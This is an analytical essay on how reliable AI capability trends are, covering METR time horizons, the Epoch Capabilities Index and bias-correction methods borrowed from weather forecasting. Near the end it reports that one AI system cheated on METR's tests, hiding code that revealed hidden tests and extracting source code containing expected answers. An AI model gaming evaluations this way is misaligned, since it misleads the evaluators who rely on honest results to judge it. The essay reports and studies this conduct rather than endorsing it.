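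| Timing | No anchor | Anchor as precise as the satellite | Perfect anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the end of the window | −0.041 | −0.023 | 0 |
| Satellite halfway, anchor at the end | −0.032 | −0.010 | +0.015 |
| Anchor halfway, satellite at the end | −0.041 | −0.032 | −0.018 |

The late anchor works best at ordinary precision, but partly because two errors happen to offset each other. With a perfect late anchor, the correction overshoots. The early anchor still reduces the total error in this example, but the part caused by drift that the anchor missed grows from 0.008 with no anchor to 0.018 with a perfect one, because VarBC gives more weight to the gap between satellite and forecast when it has a precise reference.

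An early anchor can do much worse over repeated cycles. Fowler and colleagues ran ten cycles on Lorenz 96, a toy atmosphere of 40 points on a circle, and deliberately gave the forecast model a large error. The satellite readings were 0.5 too high and the anchors were unbiased, but the anchors' error variance was four times the satellites'. With anchors halfway through the window and satellites at the end, the average error in the correction had passed −0.5 by the third cycle, so the correction was, on average, moving the satellite readings further from the truth. The error was smallest with the order reversed, and it grew less in all three cases when the anchors were more precise.

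Late anchors can also make estimates of earlier values worse. In the single-variable example, a precise reading at the end of the window worsened the estimate of the starting state, because a forecast model that drifts upwards has to start too low to arrive at the right value. Similarly, forcing a curve of the wrong shape through one accurate recent measurement improves the fit at that end and worsens it elsewhere.

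Reference data for an AI trend should be at least as recent as the newest scores it is used to correct, because older data can't show bias that developed after it was collected.

### An anchor with a bias of its own

So far we have assumed that the anchors are right on average. Fowler and colleagues call that assumption questionable and say that a biased anchor does more harm the more weight it receives.

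The balloon example from VarBC shows why. The background was 10 degrees, the satellite read 12, and ten balloon thermometers that also read 12 moved the analysis to 11.83. This was the right response if the balloons were accurate. But suppose the air is really at 10 degrees and sunlight has warmed all ten thermometers by two. The readings are identical, so the computer gives the same answer, which is now 1.83 degrees too warm. The error would be 1.2 degrees with one such balloon and 0.67 degrees with none. The computer also leaves nearly all the satellite's two-degree bias uncorrected because the balloons share it.

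The calculation cannot catch this, because the choice of anchors comes before it. ECMWF notes in its teaching slides on the method that forecasters choose which observations to correct and which to trust. Fowler and colleagues suggest enlarging the trusted group by correcting more kinds of data separately, before they enter the analysis. They name aircraft temperature readings, which tend to be too warm, as a candidate.

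When no trusted group exists, *The role of anchor observations in disentangling observation and model bias corrections* (Francis, Fowler and colleagues, 2023) suggests that correcting both the observations and the forecast model may be better than correcting only one. Dee, however, warns that a system with both corrections is more likely to attribute a bias to the wrong source. The evidence for correcting both again comes from Lorenz 96, where the experimenters know the truth. In a real system, the division of the correction between observations and model would depend on how well forecasters could describe each bias beforehand.

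Anyone who uses expert judgment to correct automatic scores of AI systems needs some evidence about the experts' own systematic errors. This could come, for example, from a second panel that grades the same work without seeing the first panel's marks.

### Independence

Machine-learned weather models are a clear example of the danger of a shared source. Since about 2022, developers have built models that learn to predict the weather from past data instead of solving the equations of physics. On several simple measures of error, these models match or beat ECMWF's conventional forecasts. *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems* (Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) examines how far those results can be trusted. Developers train the models mostly on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather like ERA-40, and evaluators mostly use ERA5 to score them.

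Suppose ERA5 is half a degree too warm over some desert. A system trained on ERA5 will learn the extra half degree, and scoring it against ERA5 won't reveal the error. A forecast with the correct temperature would score worse. Agreement between several such systems is little evidence that they are right, because they all learned from the same data. Bröcker and colleagues doubt that a group of them is as diverse as a group of climate models.

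They want evaluators to compare forecasts with both actual observations and reconstructions, but admit that this takes more expertise. Experiments with the Lorenz 96 model suggest how much the choice can matter. When Fowler and colleagues removed half of the anchors, the damage looked smaller if they scored the forecasts against the system's own analysis than if they scored them against the truth. The difference was largest when the anchors were precise.

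The scoring rule can be a shared source too. Bröcker and colleagues leave open whether it is circular to train a forecast model on one measure of error and then judge it on the same measure. One reason for concern is that many machine-learned forecasts are too smooth. When a storm's position is uncertain, blurring the storm keeps squared errors low, but people preparing for it need to know its peak winds. In forecasts of Storm Ciarán, which hit Britain and mainland Europe in November 2023, machine-learned models generally got the track right but not the strength of the wind.

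An independent check on an AI trend needs tasks and a scoring method that developers have not used to train their AI systems or to choose between versions of them. This is hard to verify from outside a company. Public tasks that meet this condition can also easily stop meeting it, since they may end up in later training data.

### Stationary bias

A bias is stationary if it is the same in the forecast period as in the period used to estimate it. An upgrade to the forecast model can change its bias, so MOS needs new equations afterward. Suppose the old version ran 3.5 degrees too warm and the upgrade reduces the bias to 1 degree. The old correction would still subtract 3.5 degrees, making the forecast 2.5 degrees too cold, a larger error than the 1 degree that would remain without any correction. In general, subtracting an outdated bias increases the error once the real bias has fallen below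 half of its old value.

VarBC keeps its corrections up to date by updating them in every cycle, but this also lets them drift. *Constrained adaptive bias correction for satellite radiance assimilation* (2016), an ECMWF memorandum, deals with cases in which a large bias in the forecast model had caused such drift. Forecasters had handled these case by case, leaving certain observations uncorrected to serve as anchors. The memorandum reports tests of an extra term in the cost function that penalises large corrections. Because the term penalises them whether or not they are justified, it makes sense only where forecasters already know roughly how large an instrument's error can be.

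Small drifts matter most to people who study trends. According to Leroy and Rodwell, modern reconstructions of past weather use VarBC to remove the effects of changing instruments, yet their climate trends still disagree by about 0.2 K per decade over the satellite era. An error of that size hardly affects tomorrow's forecast, but it adds up to 0.8 K over 40 years.

Bias corrections are especially hard to check for climate projections, because scientists fit them to observations from the past few decades but apply them to the end of the century, for which no observations exist. One way to test such a correction is to treat one climate model's output as if it were the real world, which climate scientists call a pseudo-reality. They fit the correction for a second model using the first model's past, apply it to the second model's future, and compare the result with the first model's future,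 which they know.

In an invented example, the climate model treated as reality warms from 10 to 13 degrees, and a second model warms from 12 to 16. Subtracting the past bias of 2 degrees from the second model's projection gives 14 degrees, which is still 1 degree too warm because the bias has grown to 3 degrees. By repeating this with many pairs of models, scientists can find out which kinds of correction tend to keep working as the climate changes. They can't find errors that all climate models share, because the model treated as reality has them too.

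Someone extrapolating an AI trend is in much the same position as the climate scientist, because only a bias that changes over time distorts the doubling time. A check on an AI trend must therefore estimate the bias for at least two dates, using the same method each time. Even then, it shows only how the bias has changed so far.

### Sample size

How many trusted measurements are enough? Statisticians have a direct answer for the case in which a machine grades everything and people grade a sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that combines the two and gives valid confidence intervals however bad the machine's grades are. Its simplest form estimates an average:

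$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_i - f(X_i)\bigr)$$

The first term is the average machine grade *f* on *N* cases that only the machine has graded. The second is the average difference between the trusted grade *Y* and the machine grade on *n* cases that have both. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the idea is old in survey statistics, and oceanographers use something similar. *Variational bias correction of satellite oceanographic measurements incorporating observations of the bias* adds the differences between biased satellite readings and readings assumed to be unbiased to VarBC as observations of the bias.

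The 95% interval is

$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where σ²_{f−Y} is the variance of the difference between the two grades, and σ²_f is the variance of the machine grades.

Take an AI system that attempts 1,000 tasks. An automatic test passes 60% of the answers. Experts then grade a random 50 of them and pass only 40%, or 20 answers. Assume that the test had passed 30 of these 50, and that the experts rejected ten of the 30 and accepted none that the test had failed. The difference between the grades is then 1 in ten cases and 0 in the other 40, so it has a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.16. The test's pass rate on the remaining 950 tasks is also 60%, with a variance of 0.24. The corrected estimate is 60% − 20% = 40%, with a margin of

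$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.16}{50} + \frac{0.24}{950}} \approx 0.115$$

| Grades used | Estimated success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic test only, 1,000 tasks | 60% | 57% to 63% |
| Experts only, 50 tasks | 40% | 26% to 54% |
| Both | 40% | 28% to 52% |

The automatic test gives the narrowest interval, but that interval is far from the corrected estimate. Increasing the number of automatic grades from 950 to 10,000 would shrink the combined margin only from 11.5 to 11.1 points, while 200 expert grades would cut it to about 6.

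The combined interval is only slightly narrower than the experts' own, and it could easily be wider. Suppose the experts had rejected 18 of the 30 answers that the test passed, and accepted eight of the 20 that it failed. They would still pass 20 answers in total, so the average gap would be the same. But the variance of the difference would triple to 0.48, and the margin would rise to more than 19 points, compared with less than 14 for the experts alone. The test's grades are useful in this formula only if they agree with the experts' grades case by case. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) describes an extension that adjusts the weight between the two kinds of data to make the estimate as precise as possible.

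Researchers already use such corrections when one AI system grades the work of another. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared three pairs of AI systems, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges, and calculated 90% intervals for how often one system beats the other. When the judge was substantially biased, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true value, while the corrected ones contained it about 90% of the time, as they should. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies the method to search results. Its trusted measurements were people's ratings of single documents, but the final score was for a whole query. The standard formula can't handle this mismatch in units, so the researchers had to reformulate the problem before using it.

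The guarantee for the basic version of the method rests on two assumptions by Angelopoulos and colleagues: both samples are random draws from the same population, and the machine grader did not learn from the data it is grading. If experts grade only the short tasks because the long ones take a week to read, the correction will be right for short tasks but may be wrong for the rest. Some versions of the method allow the samples to differ. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) offers an estimator that stays unbiased when the mix of cases changes, provided an assumption about the grader holds. That assumption may be reasonable for one grader over a few weeks, but it is less safe across several years of AI systems, whose answers the grader may misgrade in new ways.

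Trends also need much larger samples than single scores do. Suppose experts grade 50 answers in each of two years, and in both years the disagreement looks like the first example. The margin on the change in the gap is then

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.16}{50}+\frac{0.16}{50}} \approx 0.157$$

or nearly 16 points. The experts could show beyond doubt that the automatic test is too generous, and still be unable to tell whether it had become 10 points more generous since the year before. To measure the change to within 5 points, they would have to grade about 490 answers a year. A check on an AI trend needs enough trusted measurements to detect a change in the bias, which may take ten times as many as detecting the bias itself.

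### Where the weather comparison stops

None of this algebra depends on the atmosphere. Weather forecasters have two other advantages, though, that nobody who forecasts AI can borrow.

Known physics is one reason to rely on a bias correction. Bröcker and colleagues write that much of the confidence in conventional forecast models comes from their physical basis. If a forecast model built to conserve mass gains or loses air, its developers know they have made a mistake without needing observations to prove it. Machine-learned forecast models have no such guarantee. Their developers can check whether forecasts respect physical balances in the cases they test, but have less reason to expect this in other cases. An extrapolated AI trend has even weaker support because it isn't based on any physical law.

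Weather forecasters' other advantage is repetition. They can compare a corrected one-day forecast for a single town with the actual weather 365 times a year, so a bad correction shows up within weeks. Even so, Bröcker and colleagues urge caution about machine-learned forecast models, because most evaluations cover only a year or a few years of weather. METR's series begins in 2019, so it has room for only three two-year forecasts that don't overlap. The measured trend has also steepened since 2024, so a bias estimated on the early AI systems may be of little use for correcting forecasts of recent ones.

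Developers also respond to the measurements, unlike the weather. An AI company that sees its systems do badly on a respected test can train the next ones on similar tasks. The test score may then rise faster than the ability it was meant to measure, and a correction estimated before the test became popular would then be too small.

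## Human working time as an outside scale for AI ability

METR uses how long a test's tasks took people as its scale for AI ability. Developers can't change these times by training an AI system to do better on the test. The scale works only if the times are accurate and tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems.

### From test results to hours

METR's 228 tasks consist of 66 short ones, 157 from a set called HCAST, and five machine-learning research problems from a set called RE-Bench. To measure how long the tasks take people, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. According to METR, they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems and try to finish as quickly as possible. A task typically gets about four human attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the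 times from successful attempts only, which gives less weight to slow attempts than an ordinary average does. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.

Each AI system then attempts every task, usually six to eight times. In a note on its statistical assumptions from March 2026, METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to the results:

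$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the AI system completes a task that takes a person time *t*. Fitting the curve separately to each AI system's results gives the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed successes and failures most likely, with less weight on tasks from large families of similar tasks. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

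For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's figures give an *h* of 11 hours 59 minutes and imply a *β* of about 0.6. The curve then predicts:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 70 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and even at that length the curve predicts success more than a third of the time.

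People often read more precision into these results than METR claims. Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, replied to critics in a January note for METR (2026). He says, for example, that he has no idea whether Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. METR had first estimated it at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

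The testing software adds some uncertainty too. When METR switched software and reran its older tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. METR attributes only a small part of the changes in its January table to this switch.

### How accurate the human times are

METR had no usable human time for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people had succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. In the March note, METR estimates that about 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four.

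Even random errors of this size can bias the top of the scale upward. A task that METR lists at 20 hours might really take 12 or 30. But among the tasks with the longest listed times, overestimates will be more common than underestimates, because overestimating a task's time makes it more likely to land in that group. AI systems that solve these tasks are then credited with longer work than they did.

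METR couldn't remove the errors from its data, so it added more, measured how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to estimate the horizons without errors. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The figure is rough, because a similar amount of added error left the horizon unchanged in some simulations and more than doubled it in others. METR can't rule out any reduction from 0 to 60% for the most capable AI systems. A simpler test, which counts every task over eight hours as exactly eight, lowers recent horizons by 10 to 15%.

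These errors had little effect on the 50% horizons of AI systems before Opus 4.5. The bias seems to have grown as systems approached the end of the scale, and a growing bias makes the measured doubling time too short. If an overstatement as large as the one estimated for Opus 4.6 had built up over one year, a measured doubling time of 89 days would correspond to a true one of about 106 days.

Kwa thinks errors that depend on task length have little effect on the long-run trend, because METR's tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If the listed times are right for the shortest tasks and drift gradually to twice the true value for the longest, one of the 13 doublings is false, which changes the doubling time by only about 8%. Kwa also reports his colleague Tom Cunningham's objection that most of the longer tasks have no measured times, so a systematic error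 there could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The distortion could be large, because growth from one hour to 12 hours is only about 3.6 doublings. If the whole factor of two arises in that range, more than a quarter of the measured growth is false.

In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that METR's human times come from a very small and biased sample of its own peers. Kwa accepts that top engineers would have been faster than the people METR timed. METR also believes that its times are too long for someone who already knows the project, and suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. By contrast, METR leaves out failed attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, and this lowers the listed times. Counting an unsuccessful ten-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than ten hours would raise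 them. The net effect on the times is unknown, but it would leave the doubling time unchanged if it were the same for short and long tasks.

### Equal multiples of time, unequal gains

METR's curve assumes that difficulty for AI systems rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Their simpler version is

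$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

where *α* is the ability of the AI system and *β* is a slope that all AI systems share. The function *f* converts human time into difficulty. It is a spline, a smooth curve that can bend, though they don't allow it to fall. If *f* is a straight line, the formula becomes a version of METR's curve with one slope for everybody. METR had found that this version predicts unseen results better than its published one, so Nguyen and Fithian used it as their baseline.

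Their fuller version, a form of item-response theory, also gives each task its own difficulty. The function *f* sets the average difficulty for tasks of a given length, and a task can be harder or easier than that because of its family or its own features. The fuller version also allows the results of repeated runs by one AI system on the same task to be correlated. If the runs were independent and only task length mattered, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures, but the actual share is 83%. METR therefore learns much less from running the same task eight times than it would from running eight different tasks of the same length.

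To compare the fits, they held back about a fifth of the 79 task families at a time and predicted their results. They scored the predictions with four rules, such as the average squared gap between predicted probability and result, and weighted the tasks in three ways. Both of their versions beat the baseline on all 12 combinations of rule and weighting. Most of the gain came from AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and few of the differences for individual systems are statistically clear. For the strongest systems the three curves nearly coincide, so we can't use the new method to check whether METR's 12 hours for Opus 4.6 is right.

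The fitted *f* is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. To see what this means, take three invented AI systems and suppose that the difficulty of a task is 5 at 3 minutes, 5.5 at 30 minutes and 8.5 at 5 hours, with a slope of 1:

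| | System A (horizon 3 minutes) | System B (horizon 30 minutes) | System C (horizon 5 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 3-minute tasks | 50% | 62% | 97% |
| Success on 30-minute tasks | 38% | 50% | 95% |
| Success on 5-hour tasks | 3% | 5% | 50% |

On METR's plot, the step from System A to System B would be as high as the step from System B to System C, even though System B is hardly better than System A at anything and System C can do a whole class of tasks that System B could not do.

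METR's trend holds despite this apparent problem. Nguyen and Fithian plotted the abilities *α* instead of the horizons, after stretching and shifting them to match METR's scale. The result was almost identical to METR's own plot (*R*² = 0.996), and visibly closer to it than the horizons from their own fit. Bending the curve hardly changes the abilities, because they depend on results across all 228 tasks and the flat stretch affects only some of those tasks. It mainly changes the conversion from ability into minutes. METR's straight-line method leaves the bend out of that conversion, and Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR may be measuring ability unintentionally.

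The close match shows that the trend doesn't depend much on the shape of the curve, though not that the tasks were well chosen. For a scale like METR's to measure what people want it to, Nguyen and Fithian think the answer to five questions has to be yes:

1. Are the tasks representative of the real work that people care about?
2. Is one number for a task's difficulty and one for an AI system's ability enough to predict success?
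3. Does human time mean the same thing on every task, and has it been measured well?
4. Does human time predict how hard a task is for AI systems?
5. Is the relationship between time and difficulty the same along the whole scale?

They test only the last two and assume that the rest hold. Kwa has particular doubts about whether the tasks are representative. METR mostly designs tasks that AI systems can't yet do but might manage within a year or two, which could select for tasks on which progress is fast. Developers can also train AI systems on almost anything that a program can score, so METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the developers do to avoid overestimating performance in real work.

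For forecasts, the shape of *f* beyond the current tasks is the larger worry. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the roughly straight relationship will continue for tasks longer than a day. Predicting when AI systems will do month-long tasks therefore requires two extrapolations, one of ability over time and one of difficulty over task length. METR's data include no month-long tasks, so they cannot be used to test the second.

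### Where human time predicts success poorly

Outside software, the link between human time and AI success is sometimes strong and sometimes almost absent. For METR's study of other domains, Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks from published scores and whatever evidence of human times they could find. They treated a horizon as meaningless if, for most AI systems, doubling the human time multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. On METR's own tasks, the average factor was about 1.8.

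Competitive programming problems, mathematics contests and much other work with text and code passed this test comfortably. In the first half of 2025, the best AI systems had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on these tasks, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, though they grew at a similar rate. On one such benchmark, 75% of the failures examined were traced to inaccurate mouse clicks, which have little to do with how long a task takes. Tesla's self-driving software, which Kwa and Cheng had to measure differently, doubled its horizon only about every 20 months.

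The length of a video poorly predicted whether AI systems could answer questions about it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate, its success would fall below half only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. Kwa and Cheng suspected that the long videos contained a lot of irrelevant footage, so they ran another AI system on a benchmark that marks the relevant parts, and still found little or no relationship between length and success. But people can skip through a video, so its length doesn't measure how long they need to answer a question about it. The result therefore counts against video length as a scale, while human working time might have predicted success better.

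Human time failed to predict AI success in freelance programming, which is harder to explain. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of paid freelance jobs similar to METR's tasks, and a job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes. Yet price had no significant relationship with whether OpenAI's o1 succeeded, and Kwa wrote for METR in January 2026 that he still didn't know why. The link between human time and AI success can also weaken as AI systems improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, human time predicted success fairly well for the older GPT-4 Turbo but poorly for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered nearly every question correctly.

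The broadest evidence comes from office work. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on more than 6,000 text-based tasks derived from the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, their success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Nguyen and Fithian cite this study as a case where human time predicts AI success poorly.

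When the link is that weak, a time horizon can exaggerate a small gain enormously. Suppose an AI system's success on 90-minute tasks rises from 60% to 70%. The horizon depends on how steeply success falls with task length:

| Slope *β* | Horizon before | Horizon after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, as for Opus 4.6 | 2.9 hours | 6.2 hours | 2.1-fold |
| 0.2, an invented flatter slope | 11 hours | 104 hours | 9.1-fold |

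The two AI systems have improved by the same amount on the tasks people gave them. The flatter curve gives a much larger increase in hours only because it reaches 50% further out. Kwa and Cheng advise reporting the plain success percentage instead, and Mertens and colleagues do so in their own forecast. If recent trends persist, they expect AI systems to complete most text-based tasks at a minimally sufficient quality 88 to 97% of the time by 2030. That forecast doesn't require converting success into hours, but it covers only tasks that already seemed suitable for a language model.

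### The end of the scale

METR has too few long tasks to measure the best AI systems well. In January 2026 it more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more, but only five of these have measured human times, one fewer than before. A month later, METR (2026) called even the larger set nearly saturated.

*How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, argues that the results of that year depended heavily on just 14 tasks that take humans one to four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours and never on those of two to four hours. The fitted curve could not fall that steeply, and it put the model's time horizon at 59 minutes.

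The horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 is just as sensitive to which tasks are included. If METR leaves out the tasks it has made public, the estimate falls from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a few RE-Bench problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on these problems, and METR found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. METR says this illustrates how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

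Results on very short tasks can also change the estimated horizon, and more successes can lower it. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. AI systems occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and METR's curve can fit those failures only by becoming less steep. This moves the 50% point to longer task lengths, where there are hardly any tasks to constrain it. Removing the failures makes the curve steeper, which shortens the horizon.

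The mistake that METR fixed on 3 March 2026 worked in the same way. Its software had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve too shallow. If a curve passes through 80% success at 70 minutes, lowering its slope from 0.6 to 0.55 moves the 50% point from about 11.8 hours to about 14.5. The fix lowered the horizons of recent AI systems by up to 20%. The penalty had tended to raise the horizons of strong AI systems and lower those of weak ones, so it also made the trend look steeper. The 89-day doubling time in METR's January table predates the fix, so it is probably slightly too short.

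METR also tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. Most gave lower 50% horizons for recent AI systems, by up to 35%, but stayed inside the published intervals. METR concludes that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. Still, because most reasonable alternatives give lower horizons, the published estimates are more likely to be too high than too low.

Three months later, METR could no longer settle on an estimate at all. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public AI system it had run on its standard harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods instead of solving the task. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depends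 almost entirely on how METR counts such attempts:

| How METR counts cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

The top and bottom estimates are at least 4.6 doublings apart. That is more than a year of progress at a doubling time of 89 days, and over two and a half years at 207 days. There are arguments against each way of counting attempts in which an AI system cheats. Counting them as failures may understate the system's ability, because it might have been able to solve the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it hasn't done. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

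METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. It nevertheless judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing AI systems, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a sensible way to judge one AI system, but the judgment can't serve as a check on the trend because it relies partly on that trend.

The last AI system METR added to its running table before September 2026 was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it added on 8 May along with the warning about results above 16 hours. Longer tasks could extend the scale, but better timing can't settle how the scale applies to work done with other people. METR's tasks are all self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. METR asks whether an AI system with a three-year horizon could do a person's three-year project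 with the usual feedback from a manager, or entirely alone. Kwa says there is no right answer, because none of METR's tasks involve a back-and-forth with a person.

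## Comparing the trend with separate tests and indices

METR's trend comes from 228 tasks, and one way to check it is to look for the same trend in other tests. Several organisations have published trends for comparison. Some measured AI systems on their own tasks, so the comparison is a real check. Others only reanalysed METR's data, so agreement with METR is unsurprising.

### How the ECI joins benchmarks

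The broadest alternative is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI now combines 41 benchmarks. Most AI systems have been tested on only some of them. In the 2025 version by Ho and colleagues, the average system had been tested on seven of the 38 benchmarks. The index can still compare systems that share no benchmarks, as long as results from other systems link the benchmarks they were tested on.

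Suppose an old AI system took one benchmark, a new system took another, and a third system from the years between took both. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, the scores translate into capabilities like this:

| | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Middle system | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| New system | not tested | 50% | 4 |

The middle system's score of 88% on the old benchmark puts it 2 units above that benchmark's difficulty, and its score of 12% on the new benchmark puts it 2 units below the new one's difficulty. The new benchmark is therefore 4 units harder than the old one, so the new system is 4 units more capable than the old system.

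The comparison depends on the middle system. If some of the old benchmark's questions were in its training data and raised its score from 88% to 95%, its estimated capability would be about 3. The new benchmark would then seem one unit harder and the new system one unit more capable, though neither had changed. An error in one link carries forward to every later system. Ho and colleagues exclude AI systems with fewer than four benchmark scores, which increases the overlap between benchmarks and helps calibrate the estimates.

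They also tested how much the trend depends on the choice of benchmarks. With all the benchmarks included, the best AI systems gained 0.55 units a year. In 100 repetitions with a random subset of the benchmarks removed, the median gain was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64.

Ho and colleagues also looked for signs that developers had trained their systems for particular benchmarks. They split benchmarks created since 2024 into those on which a major developer had published a score and those on which none had. AI systems appeared 0.12 units more capable on the first group, equivalent to about two and a half months of progress, though the difference was not statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but a developer can train on tasks that resemble a benchmark without publishing a score on it.

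### From the index to hours

To express capability in hours, Ho and colleagues took the AI systems for which METR had published time horizons, picked about 60% of them at random, and fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon. The result, in minutes, is

$$\text{time horizon} = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

On the remaining 40%, the fit had an *R*² of 0.85, so the index and METR's tasks order AI systems in much the same way. Single benchmarks mostly did worse, with a median *R*² of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data. Scores on SWE-bench Verified predicted horizons worse than guessing the average. The split between fitted and test systems was random, so both groups came from the same years, and the index's result doesn't show that the formula will hold for later systems.

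A yearly gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, so the horizon doubles about every four months. The paper's main text gives about five months, but a footnote calculates four. Uncertainty in the yearly gain alone puts the doubling time between 3.4 and 5 months.

The conversion also carries over any error in METR's horizons. If a flaw in METR's tasks had made the logarithm of the horizon grow twice as fast as it should, the fitted factor of 3.69 would also be double its correct value, and the converted index would have the same error.

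Ho and colleagues extended the line to October 2028, when it reaches a capability of 4.4. They convert this to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Under their formula, 4.4 corresponds to about 1,900 hours, which is 48 working weeks of 40 hours or 11 full weeks of 168 hours. The published figure is closer to 11 than to 48, so it seems to count every hour of the week. It therefore needs to be converted before it is compared with METR's forecasts, which use a month of 167 working hours.

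### The speed-up of 2024

The index's growth can be a separate check if we leave it in its own units. Ho and colleagues fitted two joined lines to the best AI systems' capabilities and found a bend in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast. That is just below the twofold threshold they had set for detecting an acceleration.

They had first tried the procedure on simulated data, where they knew the true pace of progress. It usually detected a doubling of pace within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it still reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in up to 54% under some conditions. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study.

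Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* analyses the rescaled index more fully, covering 149 AI systems released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a new record. The best two-line fit changes slope on 8 April 2024, from 8.3 points a year to 15.5. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold. In 2,000 resamples of the records, a two-line fit beat a single line about 90% of the time on one standard criterion and 80% on a second that penalises the extra parameters more. Epoch AI did not compare the two-line fit with a smooth curve, so progress may have sped up gradually.

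In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for the same speed-up in three other series. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checked how well they predicted the rest.

| Series | Faster progress? | What it has in common with the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Yes | |
| METR's time horizons, as logarithms | Yes | Many of the same AI systems, none of the listed benchmarks |
| Mathematics index | Yes | Three of its main sources are also ECI benchmarks |
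| WeirdML V2, unusual machine-learning problems | No | WeirdML is an ECI benchmark |

The three series that sped up were best described by separate lines for reasoning systems, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for all other systems. The line for reasoning systems was two to three times as steep.

Three of the four series show an acceleration, but the mathematics index adds little independent support because it mostly repeats part of the ECI. It uses MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and a set of mock contest problems, all of which Ho and colleagues had also used, plus some results from MathArena. Only METR's horizons come from separate tasks. They also show an acceleration, but its size and date differ from the ECI's. Epoch AI's earlier analysis found that the ECI's trend steepened by 85% in April 2024 and METR's by 40% in October. The 90% interval for the ECI's date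 ends in August, before the change in METR's trend.

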